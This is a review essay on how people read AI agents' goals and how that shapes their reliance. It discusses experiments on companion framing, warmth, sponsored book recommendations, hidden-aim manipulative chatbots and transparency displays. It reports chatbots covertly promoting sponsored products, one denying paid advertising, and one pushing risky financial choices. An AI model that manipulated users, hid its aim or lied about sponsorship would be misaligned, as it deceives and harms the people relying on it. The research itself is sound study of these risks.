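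In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in general and also measured reliance. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities from 1 to 7.

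People who watched the companion video rated language models higher than the other groups did on cognitive capacities (an average of 5.00, compared with 4.47) and emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62). Yet they reported the least trust in the models' output, at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video. The other two groups fell in between.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and gave them eight obscure factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A fictitious AI system called Theta suggested an answer to each. Half of its answers were right, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again led participants to attribute more capacities to AI, but participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time.

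Attributed mind may still affect reliance. In the same experiment, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, much as Colombatto and colleagues found for intelligence. Each extra point on the 7-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. But the companion video raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point. If the correlation is causal, that increase would raise agreement from 75% to about 76.5%, a change too small for this experiment to detect.

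Emotional capacities did not significantly predict agreement. In this second study, they included "having intentions", the item closest to goals in these questionnaires. The item does not specify what the intentions are. A traveller who thinks a booking agent has intentions will trust it more if they seem good and less if they seem bad, and the two effects could cancel out across a group.

The machine video did affect reliance in one respect. All groups agreed with Theta less when it contradicted itself, but agreement dropped most among people who had watched this video. They agreed with 87% of consistent answers and 57% of inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. That is plausible in everyday use, where a contradiction often signals an error. In the experiment, however,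 Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so the extra caution could not have made reliance more accurate on average.

### The same behaviour from a different source

People's beliefs about who or what is behind an agent seem to matter less than how it behaves. In *Trust and Intentional Stance in Mental Health Conversational Agents*, Fang, Guo and Belpaeme (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how far users take the intentional stance towards such agents, then varied the type of conversation and the presumed source of the messages. The type of conversation affected trust, and a statistical analysis suggested that it did so through the intentional stance. The presumed source had no significant effect. The researchers did not control the stance people took, so liking a conversation might have raised both people's trust and their readiness to see intentions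 in the agent.

Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, asked people to read an intention directly. Participants watched an animated character look around at some building blocks and decided whether it was asking for one or just inspecting them. On some trials it made eye contact, and on some it looked at the same block twice. The researchers told participants that human data had shaped the eye movements in one half of the experiment and that an AI had generated them in the other half. This is how often the 125 people in the analysis gave the character a block:

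| What the character did | Participants believed an AI controlled its gaze | Participants believed its gaze was human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made eye contact and looked at one block twice | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Made eye contact only | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Looked at one block twice only | 59.9% | 61.4% |
| Neither | 41.2% | 39.5% |

In their abstract, Hechler and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to see a request in ambiguous behaviour when they believed the behaviour was human, but the evidence for this is thin. The ambiguous cases are the two middle rows, where the difference is less than two percentage points. The overall interaction was significant, but the difference was not significant in any single row, and neither was the interaction when the researchers analysed each half of the experiment separately. Eye contact had a far larger effect, raising the average from 51% to 87%.

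Belief did change people's expectations. They expected the "human" character to communicate better and be easier to deal with. After watching both characters, they rated them equally, although they slightly preferred the "human" character's communication when asked to compare the two directly.

Hechler and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken the intentional stance towards both characters without realising it, perhaps because eye contact triggers it automatically. If so, telling users that they are dealing with a program will not stop them reading intentions into it. Developers can also give an agent cues such as eye contact whatever its goal is. The experiment can't show which participants read the character correctly, because an animation doesn't need building blocks.

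### Warm words and wrong answers

In a text conversation, a friendly tone can have a similar effect. McKee and colleagues found that players preferred agents they saw as warm, but those agents had shown warmth by leaving the players' coins alone, whereas a chatbot can sound warm without doing anything for the user.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared a chatbot that paid compliments with a neutral one. People had a stronger sense of being with someone when the chatbot complimented them, and this feeling was associated with higher reported trust. The link was stronger for emotional trust than for trust based on reasoned judgement.

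Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people's behaviour. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right half the time. Some participants saw its answers in a neutral style, and others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could look up the answer elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

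Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards, when using the chatbot might already have changed it.

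When the chatbot was wrong, its warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the same answer. Yazan and colleagues see this as a hidden way for warmth to cause over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, with odds about 1.9 times as high, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more inclined to agree in general, with no sign that it made errors especially hard to spot. When the chatbot was wrong, its warm version also did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right. With four options, someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one.

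Participants' answers were much more strongly related to their views of the chatbot's skill. After each question, they rated how difficult it would be for a chatbot. When the rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they had agreed with the chatbot were about a sixth as high. Higher difficulty ratings went with less agreement whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so the ratings were little help in telling good answers from bad. Some people may also have rated a question as difficult because they had just rejected the chatbot's answer to it.

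### Agency and the fear of betrayal

An agent that seems to make its own choices may be harder to trust. Vanneste and Puranam make this argument in a theoretical paper and summarise it in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* They start from the premise that people need to trust something only if it could act otherwise. AI systems that learn from data are less predictable than programs that follow fixed rules, so people see them as having more agency, the capacity to think, plan and act.

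Vanneste and Puranam expect perceived agency to affect trust in two ways. As people see more agency in a system, their trust shifts from depending mainly on its designer to depending mainly on the system itself. People also dislike being betrayed, and a failure feels more like a betrayal when it comes from something that seems to have chosen it. A human name and voice might therefore make an agent seem capable and kind while also making people more afraid that it will let them down. That fear could cancel out or outweigh the gain in trust.

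A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this could affect reliance. Suppose a traveller gains one unit from a good booking and loses one from a bad booking. Letting the agent book is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time. If a bad booking also feels like a betrayal, and this costs the traveller another half unit, the agent has to succeed with probability

(1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.6

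A traveller who believes that the agent succeeds 55% of the time will now book by hand. That estimate is correct, so better information about the agent would not change the decision. Booking by hand is under-reliance if the hurt of betrayal comes from a mistake about what kind of thing the agent is, but not if that hurt is a real harm.

Vanneste and Puranam's argument still needs a direct test. It could explain why people reported less trust after the companion video, and why those who thought ChatGPT had feelings took less of its advice. But neither study included questions about betrayal, and both results have other possible explanations. In the game run by Sebo and colleagues, many people gave up points to punish a robot that had gleefully broken a promise, but this showed anger after a broken promise rather than the fear beforehand that the argument concerns. A good test would be to offer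 people two agents with the same known failure rate, make only one seem to choose freely, and record which one they let act.

### What brain recordings add

Brain research on this subject began by comparing human and machine partners. Caruana, Spirou and Brock (2017), in *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, describe imaging studies in which people's brain activity differed between when they believed a person controlled a virtual partner and when they knew a computer did. The usual explanation is that they attributed mental states to the partner they thought was human. Other researchers have studied trust with economic games. Players in these games risk a stake and then see a clear gain or loss, while people who use an AI agent often get no such clear result.

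A more recent experiment deliberately withheld the correct answers from participants. The researchers used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while 34 people judged whether 560 pictures of faces were real or AI-generated. Just after each judgement, participants saw what they believed was an AI's independent answer, but it came from a program that agreed with them 75% of the time. After every 28 faces, they rated how reliable the AI was.

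When the AI disagreed, the EEG showed a dip after about 0.3 seconds and then a rise that lasted until about 0.75 seconds. The researchers interpret this sequence as the brain noticing a conflict, turning attention to it and updating memory. Earlier studies had found similar signals when people watched a machine make an obvious mistake. In this study, participants' brains responded similarly to disagreement, even though the participants could not tell whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

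The researchers also found brain activity that varied with changes in the reliability ratings. It occurred about half a second before the AI's answer appeared, while participants were still making up their own minds about the face. The researchers suggest that people judged the AI partly by how sure they had felt themselves, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask participants how confident they were. In the type of trial where brain activity and ratings were most strongly related, more activity went with rising ratings for 25 participants and with falling ratings for the other 9.

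It can be sensible to judge an adviser by one's own confidence, because an adviser who contradicts something one knows well is probably unreliable. That couldn't work in this task because participants did no better than chance. They were right about half the time, so a program that agreed with them on three faces out of four was also right about half the time. The program's rate of agreement never changed, yet some participants' ratings of its reliability rose or fell considerably during the session. The EEG signal therefore tracked changes in trust that had no basis in the AI's reliability.

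The experiment also concerned only the AI's skill, and nobody asked participants what it was trying to do. The brain signals that followed the AI's answers occur after many kinds of unexpected event.

Activity in the regions that researchers associate with mentalizing would be more relevant, but it wouldn't show that someone had read an agent correctly. These regions include the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, towards the back of each side of the brain. Hechler and colleagues point out that seeing another's gaze can be enough to engage them, so the activity isn't certain proof that a person is thinking about goals. Even when the person is, they can be wrong. A traveller who mistakes a commission-driven agent for a faithful one is reasoning about its goals just as much as a traveller who judges it correctly. The comparisons of human and computer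 partners have the same limitation, because the activity depends on what people believe about the partner, and a false belief could produce it as easily as a true one.

To test whether brain recordings can distinguish accurate readings of an agent's goals from mistaken ones, researchers would need agents with known goals and would have to ask participants what they think those goals are. The answers alone would show who was right, but recordings could still help settle whether people's ratings in the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues guided their decisions or only justified them. EEG can time brain activity to a fraction of a second, so if researchers could identify a reliable signal of goal inference, they could check whether it appears before people hand over control or only afterwards.

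## Experiments with agents that serve someone else's goal

Online shops earn more on some products than on others, so they have a reason to make an AI agent promote the more profitable ones. Researchers can copy this arrangement by choosing what an agent promotes, then test whether people notice what it is doing and whether they follow its recommendations.

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one to receive after the study. Software marked a random fifth of the books they saw as sponsored. Participants chose believing they would get the book. Only after collecting the data did the researchers learn that they couldn't send the e-books, so they paid people the price of their book instead.

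### Five ways to choose a book

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. A second group used a chatbot that listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For a third group, the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books without admitting it. A fourth group saw the same kind of promotion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the last group, the researchers told the chatbot to promote the books and avoid arousing suspicion. The chatbots ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

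| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Promoting chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Promoting chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Promoting chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

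Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page chose one at close to that rate, and the neutral chatbot did not raise it significantly above the search page's. Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference unless the chatbot was promoting the sponsored books.

People who had used the promoting chatbot were about as confident that the book suited them as people who had used the search page. Their ratings were 3.79 and 3.85 on a five-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance.

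### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had noticed bias saw a list of the books from their session and ticked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Their accuracy was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked three books, two of them sponsored, scored 67%. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

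The overall score is therefore roughly the share of people who noticed bias multiplied by their accuracy. For the promoting chatbot without labels, that is 22.3% times 80.1%, or 17.9%. People who became suspicious could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting, so the score is low because more than three quarters of people never became suspicious.

When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% of people noticed bias, not significantly more than with the search page. Hiding the aim also made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

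This scoring can be too generous, because a person who ticked one sponsored book and missed three others got full marks. It can also be too harsh, because a person who noticed the promotion but thought it fair, or who didn't think of advertising as "bias", scored zero. This second problem is most likely to have occurred in the group with labels, where the promotion was disclosed.

### Why labels did so little

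The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%, yet 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book. This was 5.7 percentage points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a 15.2-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Without labels, promotion had pushed choices of sponsored books about 41 points above chance, so the labels may have undone more than a third of its effect or none of it. Salvi and colleagues also began recruiting the labelled group two weeks after they had finished with the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little weaker.

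Many people in this group may not have understood the chatbot's goal, even though the researchers had told them what it was going to do. Most of them did what it wanted, and 60% said afterwards that they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. The label marks a book, and the reader still has to realise that the praise next to it is a sales pitch. The result therefore doesn't clearly count against the view that people rely on an agent better once they know its goal, because the experiment didn't test that view on anyone who missed the sales pitch.

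The other 40% did notice, and a rough calculation suggests that many of them followed the chatbot all the same. Suppose that the people who noticed nothing chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time, like the group without labels. To produce the overall figure of 55.5%, the people who noticed must then have chosen them at a rate of

(0.555 − 0.601 × 0.612) / 0.399 ≈ 0.47

That is well over twice the chance rate. The assumption could easily be wrong, since people who notice bias may differ from others in ways that also affect their choices. The main results do not separate the choices of people who noticed the bias from those of people who didn't, although that comparison would address the question most directly.

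Someone who understood the chatbot's goal perfectly might still not have known which book would be better, only that the chatbot's praise was unreliable. The questions that Jones and colleagues used had only two possible answers, but a reader who distrusts the recommendation of a sponsored book has four others to choose from. The researchers in the book experiment had asked participants not to look books up online, so the chatbot was also their only source of information about those four, apart from the basic details on screen.

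Choosing the sponsored book may also have been harmless. The software picked it at random from five that matched the reader's request, so on average it was as suitable as the others. If one of the five would have suited the reader much better than the rest, the sponsored book was that one only a fifth of the time, so many of the people who chose it were over-relying on the chatbot. If the reader would have enjoyed any of the five, following the chatbot did no harm. The experiment measures how well people read the agent's goal, but it can't show whether a particular person was wrong to follow the chatbot, because nobody recorded which book each person would have picked without the promotion.

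The labelled condition is therefore good evidence that a label and a warning are not enough to protect shoppers. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that understanding an agent's goal improves reliance, because many participants probably never understood the goal, and the rest had little other information to use.

### People who noticed the steering and followed it

An earlier experiment does separate the people who noticed from those who didn't. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat with an assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then make a hypothetical choice of which to buy. The assistant ran on GPT-4, now several generations old, and the researchers randomly assigned which novel it favoured. They estimated that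 about 36% of people would have changed their choice if the assistant had favoured the other novel.

Although the paper's title suggests otherwise, 61% of participants noticed the steering. Of those, 96.3% correctly named the favoured book. Guessing would have been right half the time, so few of them can have been guessing. The steering still had a significant effect on the choices of people who noticed it. It seemed to work better on those who hadn't, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

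Nearly four in ten participants missed the steering, even though several features of the experiment made it easier to notice than in the 2026 study. The instructions explained that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants compared only two books and could earn £2 for correctly answering the questions about steering.

Werner and colleagues asked about steering only after participants had chosen, so their results don't establish that people who know an agent's goal follow the agent anyway. The question may have prompted some participants to think back and see a pattern for the first time, too late to use it in their choice. The book experiment of 2026 has the same weakness, because its question about bias also came after the choice. Asking beforehand would be no better, since the question itself would put people on their guard.

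### A change of mind after the debriefing

Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take one dollar instead. The researchers then explained the real purpose of the study, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same swap again, which gave participants one chance to act on what they had learned.

Among people who had used the promoting chatbot without labels, the share keeping their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Twenty-six people, about one in six of those who had wanted to keep their book, took the dollar instead, and 5 switched from the dollar to their book. The share fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a promoting chatbot. With the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

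After the debriefing, the labelled group gave up their books just as often as the others. If the warning and labels had made the chatbot's goal clear, these participants should have learned little from the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues infer that the debriefing was more informative than the labels, which fits the idea that many people hadn't taken in what the labels meant. But the debriefing also presented the study as one about manipulation, so some participants may have given up their book out of annoyance rather than because they now thought it a bad choice.

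Five points is a small change, but it probably understates participants' regret, because they could swap their book for a dollar but not for a different book. The stakes were also low. Even before the debriefing, more than 60% of participants in every group preferred one dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. People might look more closely at whom an agent works for when they have more at stake, such as when booking a two-week holiday.

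### Advertisements that pass for advice

Unlike shoppers, people who ask a chatbot for a meal plan or a cover letter may not expect anyone to sell them things. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people do everyday tasks like these with one of three versions of a chatbot. One had no advertisements, one worked them into its answers, and the third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link to each answer that contained an advertisement. About half the participants used versions based on GPT-4o, and the rest used versions based on the older GPT-3.5.

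In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link missed it, and only a few clicked on it. One participant saw two well-known online course companies and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references.

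These people noticed the brand mentions that were evidence of the chatbot's goal, but attributed them to a more innocent one. Their explanation was reasonable, since an honest chatbot would also mention popular brands often. The traveller has the same problem in a week when the best hotel also pays commission, because the agent would recommend that hotel whichever goal it had.

Of the GPT-4o versions, the one with unlabelled advertisements got the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness, higher even than the one with no advertisements. The labelled version got lower ratings on every measure. The labels may have affected people's opinions, but each of these groups had only about 30 people. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, write that the advertisements "influenced people’s choices about products". Many participants did say that the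 chatbot had influenced them, but the study measured their opinions and not their purchases.

Some participants tried to find out the chatbot's goal by asking it. Around 18 asked about the advertising, and many requested answers without ads. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Users can't rely much on an agent's answer about its goal if it works for someone who would rather they didn't know.

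Commercial chatbots do not have to work this way. Tang and Shin reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and had said the ads would not alter its replies. If that holds, users will see something closer to the search page in the book experiment, where sponsorship affected a book's position but not what anyone said about it.

### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a far more forceful kind of disclosure. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money or working long hours. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative.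 From then on, DISARM tagged every manipulative reply. Users who opened a tag saw the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement about the topic was, from 0 to 100. In the ordinary chat window, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position. With DISARM, they moved 3.3 points. Participants also rated the chatbot and its advice from 1 to 7:

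| Rating | Ordinary chat window | DISARM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

DISARM clearly helped people resist this chatbot. It also lowered their opinion of the chatbot's intentions more than their opinion of its ability, as one would expect if they had changed their minds about its goal.

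Before revealing the assistant's hidden aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what it had been trying to achieve. This is the question most needed in research on how people read an agent's goals, and the researchers knew the correct answer. But they asked it for exploratory purposes and do not report the responses. It is still unknown whether people who correctly identified the aim resisted it better than people who were merely wary.

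The experiment had no honest chatbot either. People who see repeated warnings about manipulation may start to discount everything they read, which was a good response here only because the chatbot was harmful. To show that DISARM improves calibration, researchers would also have to find that its users keep accepting good advice from a chatbot with no hidden aim. There is some sign of wider distrust. By the end of the study, when both groups had learned about the deception, DISARM users believed less strongly that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind (down from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7), while the other group had hardly changed (4.60 to 4.54).

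The study also suggests that the timing of a disclosure matters. When people who had used the ordinary chat window learned of the hidden aim, their average intention to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63. That is still higher than the 3.23 that DISARM users reported before anyone told them the aim outright. Learning an agent's goal after receiving its advice seems to undo only part of the agent's influence, as the small effect of the debriefing in the book experiment also suggests.

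DISARM may have worked better than the "Sponsored" labels because it pointed to particular sentences and explained their purpose. It also used the word "manipulative", which is more alarming than "sponsored", and it warned people about advice that could harm them rather than about a novel they might enjoy. Smith and colleagues tested all of its features together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. They also measured beliefs and intentions rather than actual choices, which might have changed less.

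Even with the warnings on screen, people rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, 4.6% questioned or confronted the chatbot's intentions, 28.4% argued with its claims, and 40.5% offered no resistance. People who sent more of these cooperative messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's position, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

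DISARM displays what the chatbot had already written in its plan for each reply and doesn't detect manipulation itself, which is the greatest obstacle to using it outside the laboratory. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the manipulation from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model given the same task agreed with them little more than chance would predict. To get similar warnings about a booking agent, a traveller would need to see the agent's plans, which the company earning the commission has a strong incentive to keep private.

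## Experiments that show users the agent's goals, plans or reasons

A company can help people understand its agent by showing the agent's goal, its plan before it acts, or its reasons for each recommendation. Experiments often find that these displays increase trust, which is good only if people trusted the agent too little before. A convincing study therefore has to use an agent that is sometimes wrong and check whether people rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

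### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen, Barnes and colleagues developed for people who supervise military robots and software agents. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to anticipate what comes next. The model divides what an operator should know about an agent into three levels:

| Level | What the display shows | What a booking agent might show |
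| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's goals, current actions and plans | It wants a quiet hotel near the office and is about to book one |
| 2 | Its reasoning | It rejected two cheaper hotels because guests complained of noise |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects | A bill of 420 euros and a ten-minute walk to work |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the main experiment on the model. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant used three displays in turn, one showing level 1 alone, one showing levels 1 and 2, and one showing all three levels. The agent's first plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose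 as the display showed more levels, but workload and response times did not increase.

This is better evidence than a rise in trust alone because the agent made errors. An operator who always took the first plan would have been right in only five of the eight missions, so blind trust could not have produced high accuracy.

Other studies in the same programme found similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of two interfaces, one for soldiers working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of robotic vehicles. As the agents became more transparent, teams performed better and people calibrated their trust better. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust rose with transparency, but rose no further when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. This is reassuring because showing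 uncertainty should not make people trust an agent more in every situation.

In one military experiment, access to an agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding details that created ambiguity made them more complacent and worsened their trust calibration. In a second experiment, access to the reasoning had little effect on complacency.

Mercado's agent had the same goal as the operator but lacked some facts. An agent with a different goal could fill in the same display without arousing suspicion. For example, a booking agent that earns commission could truthfully report that it had rejected two noisy hotels and that the bill would be 420 euros, but leave out that it had never considered hotels that pay no commission.

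### Reasons that raise trust and reasons that calibrate it

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust calibration within a human-robot team*, tested explanations that a robot generated automatically while people worked with it in a simulated search of buildings. They found that explanations improved both trust and team performance. According to Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, this robot could report its confidence ("I am 67% confident about this assessment"), its past accuracy, or the inputs that had influenced its assessment. Gurney and colleagues later used the same setting and found that people's ratings of a robot's kindness followed their own results.

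Cancro and colleagues explain why these kinds of information are not equally useful. A user who knows that an agent was right in 99% of tests still can't tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred where it fails. With a confidence figure that changes from building to building, the user at least has a reason to follow one piece of advice and question the next. All three kinds of information concern the robot's skill, so the experiment tested whether people understood how well the robot could detect danger, not whether they understood what it was trying to achieve.

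An experiment in Mehrotra's thesis comes closer to showing users the agent's motives, because its explanations were meant to convey integrity. The 160 participants estimated the calories in plates of food with help from an AI agent. The agent's explanations stressed honesty about its capability, transparency about how it decided, or possible biases in its data or algorithms. Participants' trust was appropriate more often when the agent disclosed possible biases, but their reported trust grew and recovered better with the explanations that stressed honesty.

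If the experiment had measured only trust, honesty would have looked like the best design. Disclosing a bias seems to help because it tells people where the advice might go wrong. The agent showed integrity only through what it wrote, so these results can't show whether people would distinguish an agent with integrity from one that had copied its phrasing.

### Choosing examples that reveal a goal

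Users may learn more from watching an agent than from reading its explanations, if they see it in the right situations. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes how to choose those situations for a simulated self-driving car. On an empty motorway, an aggressive car and a cautious one both keep to their lane at the speed limit. When another car is in the way, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

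The method treats the car's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars, how sharply it accelerates and how much it turns:

reward = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The weights θ represent the trade-offs the car makes. A person who watches it drive uses inverse planning to infer these weights rather than a single goal, and updates their belief with each example. The program is given the true weights and searches 21,216 traffic situations for the one in which the car's driving would most increase the probability that the viewer assigns to those weights. It keeps adding the next most useful situation until it has ten or another would not help.

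With the figures used earlier, a traveller who is 80% sure that a booking agent is aligned learns nothing from watching it pick the best hotel if that hotel pays commission. If the best hotel pays no commission and the agent still picks it, the probability rises to 95%. A program designed to demonstrate that an agent is aligned would therefore show it booking in a town where the best hotel pays no commission.

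The program needs a model of the viewer to predict what the viewer will learn. A perfect reasoner would rule out every objective that would have produced even a slightly different path, so the program chose just one example for that reasoner. Because real people can't see such small differences, Huang and colleagues tried several models of imprecise viewers. In the most successful model, a viewer rules out an objective only if its path would have looked clearly different from the one on screen.

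They tested the models on 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. People did significantly better with examples chosen for this imprecise viewer than with the single example chosen for a perfect one, but not significantly better than another group who had watched the car in eight situations chosen at random.

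This happened because people overgeneralised. Those who saw the car merge only in front of another car tended to assume that it always did so. They then predicted merges behind another car less well than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers changed the program so that it also covered each type of manoeuvre the car might make. People then did better than with random situations, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049, before any correction for multiple comparisons).

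This is modest evidence that well-chosen examples help people understand a machine's goal. Participants only predicted what the car would do, so the study didn't test whether they would make better decisions about when to ride in it. The method also depends on the good faith of whoever uses it. A company whose agent favours hotels that pay commission could search for examples that hide this goal, and demonstrate the agent only in towns where the best hotels pay commission.

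### Finding the decisions that matter

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, chose examples by how much was at stake in them. In most situations it hardly matters exactly what a self-driving car does. A critical state is one where it matters a great deal, such as when the car in front brakes hard. They measured this with

criticality of a state = value of the best action − average value of all actions

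where the value of an action is the total reward the system expects if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. On an empty road the best steering move might be worth 10 and the average one 9.8, a difference of 0.2. Behind a braking lorry the figures might be 10 and −30, a difference of 40. The values come from the system's own learning, so the list of critical states reveals what the system itself has come to treat as important.

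The researchers ran each driving system for 10,000 time steps, sorted the most critical tenth into ten groups of similar situations, and showed viewers the most critical example from each group. Viewers can use these examples to decide when to intervene. They can leave the car alone in a dangerous kind of situation if it handled that kind correctly in the examples. If the examples don't include a kind of situation they consider dangerous, they should take over there, because the car may not detect the danger.

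Sixty people compared two driving systems, one of which had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Some participants saw each system's critical states, some saw it act in random states, and some watched it drive for a minute. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in a set of new situations. Those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse system than from the better one, but the other two groups were not.

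People who had seen the critical states were also less inclined to take over from either system. The display therefore raised reliance overall and directed more of it to the better system, which is close to what a test of calibration should look for. But the significant result combines seven dangerous situations, only some of which the worse system failed. It shows that people were warier of the worse system, but not that they would have intervened at the right moments. Their trust ratings also favoured the better system, but not significantly.

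An earlier test by Huang and colleagues suggests that viewers find it hard to notice what a set of examples leaves out. They gave 72 people examples of a system playing the video game Pong. Trust fell sharply when the examples included a wrong move, but not significantly when they left out an important kind of situation. Almost half of those who had seen the system handle a critical situation correctly would still have taken over in a similar one.

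### Plans that look right

An agent based on a language model can write out its plan in ordinary sentences before it acts, which gives the user a chance to catch mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent had written a good plan and three for which its plan was flawed.

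Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. About half of them could edit the plan first. The other half, 127 people, had to take it as it was, which makes their answers the easiest to compare. The last column below gives the results when the agent also carried out the plan without help:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
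| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

People trusted flawed plans as often as good ones, 87% of the time on average across the tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were plausible. Each had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and left no room for improvement.

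The currency task shows that a plan can look correct and still fail. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, as participants had learned in a tutorial, so it skipped one of the transactions. A reader would not find this problem by checking that the plan included everything in the request, only by working out how the agent would carry out each step.

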